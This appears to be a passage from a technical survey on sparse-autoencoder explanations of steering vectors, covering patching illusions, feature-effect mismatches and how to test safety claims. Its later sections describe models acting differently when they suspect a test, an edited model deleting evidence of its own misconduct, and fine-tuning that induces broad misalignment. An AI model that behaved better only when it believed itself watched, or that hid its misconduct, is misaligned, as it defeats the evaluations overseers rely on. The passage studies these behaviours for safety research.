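Patching the first or second unit alone doesn't change the output. Patching the mixture gives exactly the right output, because the patch reads the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and writes half of it to the second. But this sets the second unit to 2, a value no input can give it.

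Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on unfinished sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person to whom John gives something. The model has to answer "Mary", and earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. They nevertheless used gradient descent to find a direction in that MLP whose patching reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, which by itself can't affect anything, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP slightly *increased* the preference. A direction that they found in the same way in the residual stream passed these tests, with reductions of 140.7% for the full direction and 127.5% without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore. (A reduction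 of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

They also found a working direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, use the same small network to argue that the main test is unsound. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit, (0, 0, 1), as the genuine direction. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the output changes by only 20% of the intended amount. The test therefore wrongly classifies the genuine direction as an illusion. This happens because natural activations vary along (1, 0, 1), and this variation can be partly in directions that have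 no effect through later weights.

Wu and colleagues find the experiments weak too. The direction in the MLP made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The measure of preference can also mislead, since moving the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% but doesn't change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it may not generalise. Wu and colleagues would rather say that these directions reflect how networks distribute information than call them illusions.

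Makelov and colleagues anticipated part of this. They concede that the labels in the small network are artificial, because rotating its hidden layer puts the mixed direction in the place of the third unit. For real models, they rely on the view that attention heads and MLPs are meaningful parts with different jobs. Their reasoning predicts a pair of signals that normally cancel in almost every MLP between two communicating components. It would be strange if all of those MLPs were really involved, which is a reason to doubt that the MLP in layer 8 is involved just because it contains such a pair of signals about the names.

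The reply shows that the test can't distinguish genuine directions from spurious ones when used alone. It does less to defend directions found by optimisation, since nobody disputes that the mixed patch gives the second unit a value it never has otherwise. That is a serious defect, whatever one calls it, if the claim is about how the network normally computes its output.

### What this means for optimised features

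Added vectors make the problem easier to run into than patching does. A patch needs the first unit to supply a difference, but an added vector can go straight to the second. In the small network, the steering vector for changing 1 into 5 is

v = (5, 0, 5) − (1, 0, 1) = (4, 0, 4)

and it works entirely through the third unit. Suppose that a dictionary has one feature for each unit, and that a researcher looks for weights that raise the output by 4 while keeping the sum of the weights small, much as task vector cleaning does. The third feature needs a weight of 4 and the second needs only 2, so the search picks the second. The explanation is short and its recovered effect is 1, but its only feature is absent from v and inactive on every possible input.

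Cleaning would probably avoid this mistake because it starts from the features that the encoder finds in v. A search through the whole dictionary lacks that protection. Requiring a stronger effect wouldn't help either, because a penalty on size favours the directions that have the most influence on the output per unit, whether or not they are used.

The original edit can itself work in an unnatural way. Grant and colleagues construct another small network in which the plain difference between two class averages changes the network's answer from B to A. For one of the two B inputs, this works only because the edit activates a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. An explanation that replaced this unit with one the network normally uses for A would describe the network more accurately but the edit less accurately. A faithful explanation has to act through the same pathway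 as v, even if the model would never use that pathway on its own.

One can check this by recording the activations in later layers with v added and with v-hat added. In the small network, the second unit stays at 0 when v is added but rises to 2 when the optimised explanation is added. No measurement of the output would reveal this difference.

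## From feature labels to the effects of the edit

Even if an explanation reconstructs v exactly and lists only features that were active on the prompts behind the edit, the reader still has to work out from the labels what the edited model will do. An exact fit doesn't guarantee either of the two things this requires: that each label indicates what adding the feature's direction does, and that the effect of the whole list is the sum of the effects of its items.

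### What a feature's activity says about its effect

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on months when they follow a day, as in "1st of January". Most people would label it "months" or "dates". Adding its direction makes the model write the digits of years. This makes sense because the year usually comes next in a date, but a reader who saw "months" in an explanation would probably expect text about months. Similarly, adding a feature active on "say" increases the activity of a feature for "hello". The researchers picked the month feature as a striking example, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

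*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) provides a more systematic test. Researchers often find the features behind a behaviour by looking for those whose activity rises and falls with it. The paper tests how well this association predicts the effect of an edit, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and finding the last letter of a word.

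For each feature and task, they compared prompts that had the same answer and the same length. They fitted a line relating the log-probability of the correct answer to how far the activation at the last token extends along the feature's direction d. The slope β is a prediction: adding one unit of d should raise the log-probability by β. They then added and subtracted a short length ε of d and measured the actual rate of change,

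T = (F(x + εd) − F(x − εd)) / 2ε

where F is the log-probability, and averaged T over the prompts.

They did this for the features with the largest slopes, up to ten per task, which gave 380 feature-task pairs. The median slope was about 130 times the steering effect in GPT-2 and about 400 times in Gemma 2 9B, with Gemma 2 2B and Llama in between. The slope had the wrong sign for 50% of pairs in GPT-2, 43% in Gemma 2 2B, 21% in Gemma 2 9B and 40% in Llama.

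It is well established that the slope is larger than the estimated effect, although choosing features for their large slopes makes the difference look worse than it usually is. For features chosen by another statistical method, the slope was about 22 to 36 times the estimated effect. The evidence for wrong signs is weaker, because nearly half of the signs still disagreed when Guo and colleagues simulated a world in which every true slope equals the feature's effect and only sampling noise separates them. A more reliable count includes only the 80 pairs for which both the slope and the estimated effect differ significantly from zero. Of these, 22 had opposite signs, none of them in Gemma 2 9B.

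The gap has two causes. First, other parts of the activation change along with the feature. Suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A line fitted to the first entry has a slope of 1, but editing the first entry alone does nothing. Second, the slope compares prompts whose activations may be far apart, while the effect of a small edit depends on how the model responds near each activation. Guo and colleagues show that these two errors add up exactly to the difference between the slope and the average gradient along d. In their data, each error was typically 40–73% as large as the slope.

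More data of the same kind can't always solve this. Two models could respond identically to every activation that natural text produces, but differently to an edit that moves activations in a direction in which they never naturally vary. No statistic computed from natural activations and outputs could distinguish the two models.

The gradient can predict the edit's effect with one backward pass per prompt. For very small pushes it must agree with T, and it did for all 380 pairs. In a stricter test, with a push as long as the feature's maximum activation, the gradient still gave the right sign for 93–98% of pairs, compared with 50–76% for the slope. At five times that length, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half its own size for 39–60% of pairs, so the effect of a strong edit has to be measured with an actual steering run.

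We can usually learn even less about a feature's effect from its label than from the slope, because the label doesn't refer to the model's output. A weight computed by encoding the prompts and subtracting the results doesn't refer to the output either.

### One feature, many contexts

A label could also fail because the edit has no single effect to describe. Adding d always moves the activation in the same direction, but the later layers can turn that shift into different changes in the output depending on the prompt.

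Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effect varies in Gemma 2 2B, using three SAEs of different designs with about 65,000 features each. They removed an active feature from the SAE's reconstruction on up to 64 prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Each prompt thus gave one long vector of changes. After scaling these vectors to length 1, they computed the average cosine similarity between pairs:

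C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ u_i · u_k

where u_i is the scaled vector for prompt i, n is the number of prompts, and the sum runs over all pairs of different prompts. A value near 1 means that the feature does the same thing everywhere.

Few features had a single consistent direction of effect. Among features active on nearly every prompt of a task that depends on the context, such as copying an earlier word or applying a made-up rule, 3 of 239 did, counting each feature once per task and SAE. A second group came from a method for finding features that control which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 features in this group with enough data, 25 had a single direction, and between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that lay mostly within a few shared directions.

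Features can still matter despite these figures. In one SAE, removing nine features for a task of matching words to labels cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. A label can also be right when a feature's effects vary. A feature that helps the model produce antonyms ought to favour "cold" after "hot" and "slow" after "fast". Its effects on the next token then have no common direction, but "produces antonyms" describes all of them. Hoang and colleagues also look at every token at once, whereas an explanation of a refusal vector only has to predict refusals, which may respond more consistently. Their tests found no clear pattern for many features, possibly because the effects were too small or too few to classify. The results do rule out measuring a feature's typical effect on a few prompts and assuming that it holds on the rest.

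### Do better labels mean better steering?

Labels differ in quality, so poor labels might explain most of the mismatch. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and compared two scores for each.

For the interpretability score, a language model writes a label for a feature and then uses it to predict which new passages activate the feature. For the steering score, the researchers add one feature at a time, and a judge rates whether the answer contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. They measure how the two scores relate with Kendall's τ, which is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

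Over all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. τ was highest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features, and slightly negative among those with 520 or more. Since both scores are averages for a whole SAE, we can't use them to determine whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one from the same SAE.

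The paper also reports a τ of −0.069 between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage by which feature selection improved its steering score. Wang and colleagues selected features that strongly change how confident the model is about its next token. The near-zero τ shows that more interpretable SAEs don't get larger percentage gains from this selection, but they could still steer better after it. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable one's from 0.2 to 0.4. Both improve by 100%, so interpretability doesn't predict the improvement, but the more interpretable SAE steers better before and after. The τ therefore doesn't establish the abstract's claim that the link between interpretability and utility vanishes for the most effective features.

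The selection raised the average steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. Some of the gain comes from the researchers testing several subsets for each SAE and keeping the best. Still, a quick measurement of a feature's effect on the output evidently adds information that the SAE's interpretability score lacks.

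### Forecasting side effects

An engineer may not need feature labels to predict side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used statistics available before any steering to try to predict how cleanly a feature would steer. The study covers 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Duan measured two aspects of a clean effect. *Stability* is how similar the changes in next-token scores are across contexts. *Collateral spread* is the number of features in a later layer whose activity changes by more than a small threshold. Duan also divided this number by the size of the effect on the output. The statistics include how crowded the dictionary is around a feature's direction, how often the feature is active alongside others, and how strongly its direction would affect the next-token scores if it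 went straight to the output.

Predictions from these statistics had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of changed features, depending on the model. They were clearly better than predictions from how often or how strongly a feature is active. In Gemma, however, they had a correlation of only 0.03 with a second measure of stability, which treats opposite effects as consistent.

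A practical test is to steer on new text with features the method predicts to be clean and with features it predicts to be messy, then compare the effects.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Spread per unit of effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.486 and 4.010 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
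| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

The features predicted to be clean did better on both measures only in GPT-2, and the difference in spread there isn't significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, while the direct effect on the output was the best predictor of spread in Llama. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary with four times as many features, the selected features no longer had less spread, but some were more stable. Anyone using the method would therefore first have to steer with a sample of features from their own model and dictionary to fit the predictions.

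The method also predicts only how much else will change, not what. It could show that editing a happiness feature will have many side effects, but not that the model will comply with more harmful requests. Finding that out still requires labels that describe effects, or a test on harmful requests.

### When separate effects don't add up

Even if every label correctly described what its feature does when added alone, the reader would still have to work out the features' combined effect. The decoder adds feature directions together, but the later layers aren't linear, so two features can reinforce or cancel each other in ways that adding either one alone wouldn't reveal.

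*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, by Ma, Mei and Sala, introduces a measure of this called the *SAE Additivity Residual*. The procedure takes the 16 most active features on a prompt and removes various subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation alone, including the SAE's error. For each subset S of features that stay, it records a behavioural response g(S), such as the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. It then fits the best additive model,

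a(S) = θ_0 + Σ θ_i

where the sum runs over the features in S. The residual is the average squared error of this model divided by the variance of g, with every subset counting equally. Zero means that single-feature effects explain all the variation, and 0.05 means that they leave 5% of it unexplained.

An example with two features is enough to show what the number means. In it, the response is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both.

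| Features present | Response | Best additive model | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |

The variance of the responses is 1.1875. The additive model is wrong by 0.25 in every row, so its average squared error is 0.0625, and the residual is 0.0625/1.1875, or about 5% of the variance. Despite this small residual, someone who measures each feature alone and adds the results predicts 2 for the pair, when the true response is 3.

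The additive model does better because it uses each feature's average effect over all combinations instead of its effect alone. Here that average is 1.5, since each feature has an effect of 1 when the other is absent and 2 when it is present. Someone reading the labels knows at best what each feature does alone, so by the same measure their prediction has an error of 0.25/1.1875, or 21%.

The gap can be much larger with more features. Suppose that each of 16 features raises the response by 1 on its own, and that every pair present adds another 1. All 16 together then give 16 + 120 = 136, while the separate effects add up to 16. Yet the residual is only 2.5% of the variance, because each of the 120 pairs adds just 1/16 to the unexplained variance, 7.5 in total, while the single features account for the other 289. This case is extreme because all the interactions point the same way, and in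 a real model many would cancel. But it shows that a small residual doesn't justify adding up effects measured one at a time.

Ma, Mei and Sala estimated the residual in 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. The median over prompts was above zero in all 57, though often small. In the main comparison, which covers six behaviours at one fairly late layer in each of three models, the median ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. It was usually larger in earlier layers, where more computation follows the edit. On a name-copying task in GPT-2, for example, it was 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.013 at layer 10. Removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected if the model is nearly linear for small edits.

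The same experiments provide some of the better evidence in favour of SAE features. Rotating the axes can turn any set of 16 feature contributions into 16 other vectors that span the same space and have the same sum. The rotated vectors describe the activation equally well, so they should combine just as simply if SAE features are an arbitrary choice of axes. But the SAE features had the lower median residual in all 18 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large, as for subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, where the median was 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the rotated vectors. For comparing numbers in the same model, the medians were nearly equal, at 0.065 and 0.066.

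Part of this advantage may arise because a few features cause most of the response. If one feature causes almost all of it, that feature has little to interact with, and a rotation spreads its contribution over all 16 vectors. Even so, this test is harder to pass by accident than a test of whether the labels sound plausible, because it depends on what the model does with the features.

Steering was much less additive. Ma, Mei and Sala took 16 published features for Llama 3.1 8B, each added at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions for 1,024 combinations of them. They fitted an additive model to half of the combinations and tested it on the rest. It left the residual of 0.64 mentioned earlier, and its predicted ranking of the combinations had a rank correlation of 0.587 with the true ranking. Adding an interaction term for every pair of features raised the correlation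 to 0.779. When they instead removed features already active on a prompt, the additive model's average correlation was 0.978, and the pair terms raised it to 0.996.

The effects of adding features thus seem harder to predict than the effects of removing them, but the two experiments also used different measures. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between wrong and right, so even effects that add up perfectly inside the model can look irregular in a count of correct answers. The results also varied by subject. The additive residual was 0.22 for engineering and 0.92 for chemistry, and for law the interaction terms made the predicted ranking worse. Longer lists of features tended to be less additive. In a smaller run, the residual was 0.26 with six steering features and 0.79 with twenty.

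In the comparison of six SAEs described earlier, this residual predicted sign errors better than reconstruction error did. It also better predicted the loss from using the additive model to pick the best combination, with correlations of about 0.2, compared with almost none for reconstruction error. The advantage is modest, especially since the researchers computed the residual and the loss from the same test combinations.

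The residual averages over all subsets, while an explanation of v concerns one combination, with all the listed features at their given weights. A direct check for that combination is to steer with each weighted feature alone, add up the changes, and compare the total with the change that v-hat produces. With n features, this takes n + 1 steering runs. If the two differ greatly, the explanation can still describe the vector exactly, but it isn't reliable for predicting behaviour feature by feature.

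### Measuring what the whole edit does

A researcher can avoid both problems by measuring the effect of the complete edit and using features only to describe the result. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy do this by comparing texts. They let the model write several hundred short passages with the edit and several hundred without it. They then run both sets of text through the model, encode the activations, and average each feature's activity over all tokens. The result is

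y = mean f(edited text) − mean f(unedited text)

where f is the SAE's encoder. The month feature got its description this way: the features that rose most included ones for the number two, the space before a number and the last digit of a year.

This procedure uses labels only to describe which features the text activates, which is what they are good for, and it gives the encoder the kind of input it was trained on. The edit can be any vector, so the measured effect of v includes whatever r contributes, along with any interactions between features. Reading a vector through the values that attention heads copy, as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal, also describes what happens downstream of the edit, but it covers only part of the vector's effect, while the generated text reflects all of it.

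The paper's main purpose is to build better steering vectors. The researchers measured y for 50,000 vectors from the decoder of a larger SAE and fitted a linear map from vectors to effects. Their method, *SAE-Targeted Steering*, uses this map to target a single feature. Soo and colleagues later used the same map to target many features at once. On nine topics in Gemma 2 2B, SAE-Targeted Steering had an average score (success times coherence) of 0.360, compared with 0.129 for adding the relevant feature's own direction and 0.217 for vectors made by subtracting average activations. It scored highest on seven of the topics. For London, the feature's own direction scored 0.006 and the targeted vector scored 0.538. So even when an SAE has a feature with the right label, another direction may be far better at producing text that matches the label.

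The measured list also has gaps. The largest change for the month feature, more than three times the next one, was in a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. An effect with no matching feature in the dictionary can't have its own entry on the list. The averages also depend on the prompts. These experiments used open-ended beginnings such as "I think" and passages of 32 tokens, which would be unlikely to reveal an edit that makes the model more compliant only when someone asks for something harmful. A useful list would need prompts chosen to test for the side effects of concern.

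Using the linear map to reduce the number of measurements brings back the problem of combination because, under the map, the predicted effect of a sum of vectors equals the sum of their predicted effects, apart from a constant. For an important edit, generating the text and measuring the effects is safer.

The list of effects doesn't show which part of v causes which effect, and someone who wants to repair the edit needs to know this. They can use the decomposition to find out, by removing one of its features from v and measuring y again. The difference between the two lists of effects shows what that feature contributes to this edit when the rest of v is present.

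## What a safety claim needs from a feature explanation

Suppose a company wants to know how its model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Its researchers find a vector they can subtract to make the model mention tests less often, and they explain that vector with a list of features. In a safety report, they might cite the list as evidence that the edit acts through a named concept, here the suspicion of being tested, and that it changes nothing else that matters. If a bad behaviour stops when they switch some features off, they may also want to claim that the behaviour is gone. These claims need different evidence, and a list of features isn't enough for any of them.

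### What each claim requires

Showing that an edit acts through a concept requires evidence that the concept is part of v, that adding its direction does what the label suggests, and that v's effect depends on it. The prompts used to make v can show whether the concept was present, and a steering run can show what its direction does. To test the dependence, researchers can remove the feature from v and measure how much of the effect disappears, or compare activations in later layers. Matching v's behaviour isn't enough, because different vectors can have the same measured effect. Researchers can use the list of features only to choose which concepts to test.

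The claim that nothing else changes covers every behaviour anyone might care about, including effects of the remainder r, which has no labels. Evidence for it has to come from tests of other behaviours, and such tests only give an upper limit. If a bad outcome occurs in none of n independent trials, the highest rate p that is still compatible with this at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

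so p is roughly 3/n. A hundred clean trials leave room for a rate of 3%, and it takes about 300 to get down to 1%. Even then, the limit holds only for prompts like the ones tested.

The claim that a behaviour is gone is even harder to support. If the behaviour stops when certain features are off, those features contributed to it on those prompts, but the model may have other ways of producing it. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressing chosen features doesn't necessarily remove a behaviour. Listing more features doesn't solve this, because the claim also covers everything not on the list. The relevant evidence comes from searching hard for the behaviour while the features are off, and failing to find it shows only that it is hard to find.

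### Testing an explanation against the edit

The obvious test is to run the model on the same prompts with v and then with v-hat, both at equal coefficient and at equal length, because v-hat is usually shorter. If v-hat comes from a least-squares fit that accounts for 64% of v's squared length, it is 0.8 times as long as v, so matching the lengths means multiplying v-hat by 1.25. The equal-coefficient run tests the explanation with its listed weights, and the equal-length run tests whether v-hat's direction is as effective as v's.

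If effects are proportional to length, a recovered effect of 0.8 at equal coefficient becomes 1 at equal length. The explanation then points in an equally effective direction, but r still supplies a fifth of the original effect. A recovered effect of 1 at equal coefficient becomes 1.25 at equal length, so r was adding length to v without adding to the effect. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* when they compared methods of editing a model. The same coefficient means different things in different methods, so they compared edits by how far each one moved the activation.

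Next, add the remainder alone. Any effect it has is one that the labels don't cover, and it may be on a behaviour that v-hat leaves untouched, so the tests for side effects should include r too. Finding no effect is less informative, as some invented numbers show:

| Vector added | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| r | 10% |
| v-hat | 20% |
| v | 40% |

r has no effect on its own, but adding it to v-hat gives v and raises refusals by 20 points, which is two thirds of v's whole effect. One should therefore report both the effect of r alone and the difference between the effects of v and v-hat.

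To catch differences that a single behavioural measure would miss, compare the model's complete next-token predictions. Write p_0, p_v and p_v-hat for the predictions without an edit, with v and with v-hat, all on the same text. A useful ratio is

mean KL(p_v ‖ p_v-hat) / mean KL(p_v ‖ p_0)

It is 0 if the two edits give identical predictions, and 1 if v-hat approximates the edited model's predictions no better than making no edit.

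This comparison can still miss rare events. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of choosing to delete a file when edited with v and a 1% chance when edited with v-hat. If nothing else differs, the KL divergence at that token is less than 0.007. A difference this small would disappear in an average over ordinary text, although deletions have become ten times as likely. So a safety claim still needs direct tests of the behaviours that would do the most harm, even if they have no apparent connection to the edit. For a vector that removes suspicion of tests, these would include compliance with plainly harmful requests and honesty about mistakes.

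All of these runs need controls. Random features with the same weights test whether the choice of features matters, and random vectors of equal length test whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. For a steering vector, differences between unrelated activations are a stricter control, since they tend to disturb a model more than uniformly random vectors do. If the list of features came from an encoder, the controls should include running a vector of zeros through the same encoder.

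The prompts should also be new, and some should differ in format from those used to derive v. Gao and colleagues had to reassign the letters to discover that their vectors pushed towards answer letters.

Before running any experiment, researchers should write down which behaviours the explanation predicts will change, in which direction and by roughly how much, and which will stay the same. Almost any result looks natural once one knows it. A good baseline is the predictions of someone who knows only the vector's name, such as "refusal vector". If those predictions are equally good, the list of features has added nothing to them.

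### Why averages mislead

The recovered effect is usually a ratio of averages, so it can be perfect when the two vectors agree on no prompt at all:

| Prompt | Effect of v | Effect of v-hat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The recovered effect is 1/1 = 1. If A is a request for help with a weapon, B is a request for a recipe, and the effect is a greater tendency to refuse, then v makes the model safer and v-hat makes it less useful.

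A measure that compares the vectors prompt by prompt exposes the mismatch. Let e_i be the effect of v on prompt i and ê_i the effect of v-hat. Then

E = Σ (e_i − ê_i)² / Σ e_i²

is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for a vector that does nothing. Here it is (4 + 4)/4 = 2, so v-hat predicts v's effects worse than an explanation with no effect would. When the model samples its answers at random, some disagreement is only noise. Running v twice and computing E between the two runs shows how much.

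Averages can mislead about side effects in the same way. An edit that makes the model more honest on half the prompts and less honest on the other half can leave average honesty unchanged.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of being tested

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* is a useful real example because it reports some of these controls and discusses several of the weaknesses. Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On a set of *honeypots*, artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the feature that increased most was labeled "fake or suspicious content".

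The researchers picked this feature and three others that had become more active on such tests. The other three were for fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. The researchers also made four contrast vectors, each from a single pair of prompts. One was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They found six more features by less systematic methods, such as looking for directions close to the contrast vectors. They then steered against each of these 14 vectors at every token.

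For the ten features, the vector put into the model was itself a dictionary direction, so there was no remainder and only the label could be wrong. The labels were also better than most, because the researchers looked at the words each direction directly promotes as well as the text that activates it. The contrast vectors had no feature explanation. Their names came from the wording of the prompts, so they describe how the vectors were made rather than what they do.

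| Test | Unedited model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention tests less often. Most vectors led to misaligned actions on none of the prompts or on 1–5% of them. Without any edit, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage prompts.

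As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features produced no misaligned actions, so strong steering alone probably didn't cause the misbehaviour. But they did make the model mention tests somewhat less often, so part of the reduction seen with the chosen features wasn't specific to their concepts.

The random-feature control fits the ten features better than the four contrast vectors, whose lengths varied. Even at equal length, a random feature may change the model's predictions much less than a feature chosen because it is active on these prompts, so it would help to use random features that change the predictions by the same amount. The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand for the largest visible effects and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. This filter removes obvious damage,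 but it can miss cases where the model loses some judgement and still writes clearly.

In one transcript, the model, playing an assistant at a company, could delete evidence of its own misconduct without leaving a record. Without the edit, it refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered against the contrast vector for testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files, without reasoning about the deletion. They suggest that the edit may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action without much ethical thought, or may have impaired its reasoning. In either case, the edit would have done more than remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

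The researchers also consider whether their vectors combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour. They can't rule this out but think it less likely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the features' examples don't seem to be about ethics. This is an argument from labels, and such arguments can fail. In Claude Mythos Preview, for example, amplifying the feature for risky code suppressed risky searches. The result on financial crimes is better evidence. If the vectors removed ethical restraint, one might expect misbehaviour there too, although the scenarios may just be less tempting.

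In the SAE comparison, the feature that rose second most on the honeypots was for refusals and cautious language. Steering against that feature would be a further control, because it would show what a loss of caution looks like. If doing so caused misbehaviour on the same prompts and in the same style as steering against "fake or suspicious content", the explanation in terms of suspicion would be much weaker.

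The mistake that matters most depends on the conclusion. The researchers conclude that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, which would be wrong if the vectors had removed caution instead of suspicion. They also take the low rates of misbehaviour as a sign that the model is genuinely fairly aligned, which would be wrong if the vectors had stopped the model from mentioning tests but not from suspecting them. The researchers think that some features may relate more to what the model says than to what it recognises.

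A second experiment used longer conversations, in which another model played an auditor. Steering against "fake or suspicious content", or against the fiction vector, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. The model mostly followed harmful instructions and didn't pursue bad goals of its own. In one conversation it used forbidden personal data while still stating that this violated the rules, which suggests that the edit changed how much the rule influenced its choice.

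The researchers also checked whether four of the features affect the model's behaviour when nobody steers it. They took 1,000 answers to the honeypots from an earlier version of the model and tried to use the features' activity to predict which answers were misaligned. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the prediction was better than chance but weak, and the researchers say the features explain only a small part of the variation in behaviour. This suggests that the features normally contribute little to the model's conduct, even though steering them can change it.

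### Later system cards

The question has since become more pressing. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model shows significant awareness of tests and reasoning about being graded, and that it doesn't always mention them. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice. The judge gave such scores to 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction,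 the awareness changes behaviour.

The objection is a good one. Such a score comes from reading the model's internal state, so producing it doesn't require adding a vector. A judge can find that the model recognised a test and then declined to delete a file, and still not know whether it would have deleted the file if it had not recognised the test. A safety claim needs what cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, meaning that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. How often a model notices tests doesn't determine whether it has this property. Steering experiments try to measure the property directly, so it matters a great deal whether the vector removes only the model's awareness of being tested.

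One claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that severe misalignment across many situations is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the company's alignment assessment. One limitation is that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. A steering experiment can reduce that doubt only if its vector removes the awareness without making the model more cautious in other ways. Otherwise the edited model could look safer than the deployed one.

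### Persona vectors and persona features

In the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues made vectors for three traits of a model's apparent character (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used system prompts to encourage or discourage each trait, then subtracted the average activations on the discouraged answers from the average on the encouraged ones. Adding a vector strengthened its trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait when fine-tuning had introduced it.

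The researchers put the plain difference vectors into the model. They also looked for SAE features with similar directions, and those near the evil vector included features for insults and cruelty. This search produces a list of features, not a weighted sum, so there is no v-hat to substitute for v and no remainder to test. The list makes the vector's name more believable but doesn't show how much of the effect comes from each feature.

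The researchers used a general knowledge benchmark to test for damage to other capabilities. Subtracting a vector after fine-tuning could lower the model's score, while adding the vector during fine-tuning limited the trait's growth with less damage. They concluded that such vectors are useful for monitoring and controlling traits. Their behavioural tests support this conclusion without any feature explanation. But the benchmark would not detect changes in traits such as willingness to contradict a user, so the claim that nothing else changes would need more tests.

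*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from OpenAI, starts from features instead. The researchers studied models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad material, such as insecure code or incorrect advice. They identified the SAE features whose activity rose most after this training and steered with them. They called the one that stood out the "toxic persona" feature because it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less common.

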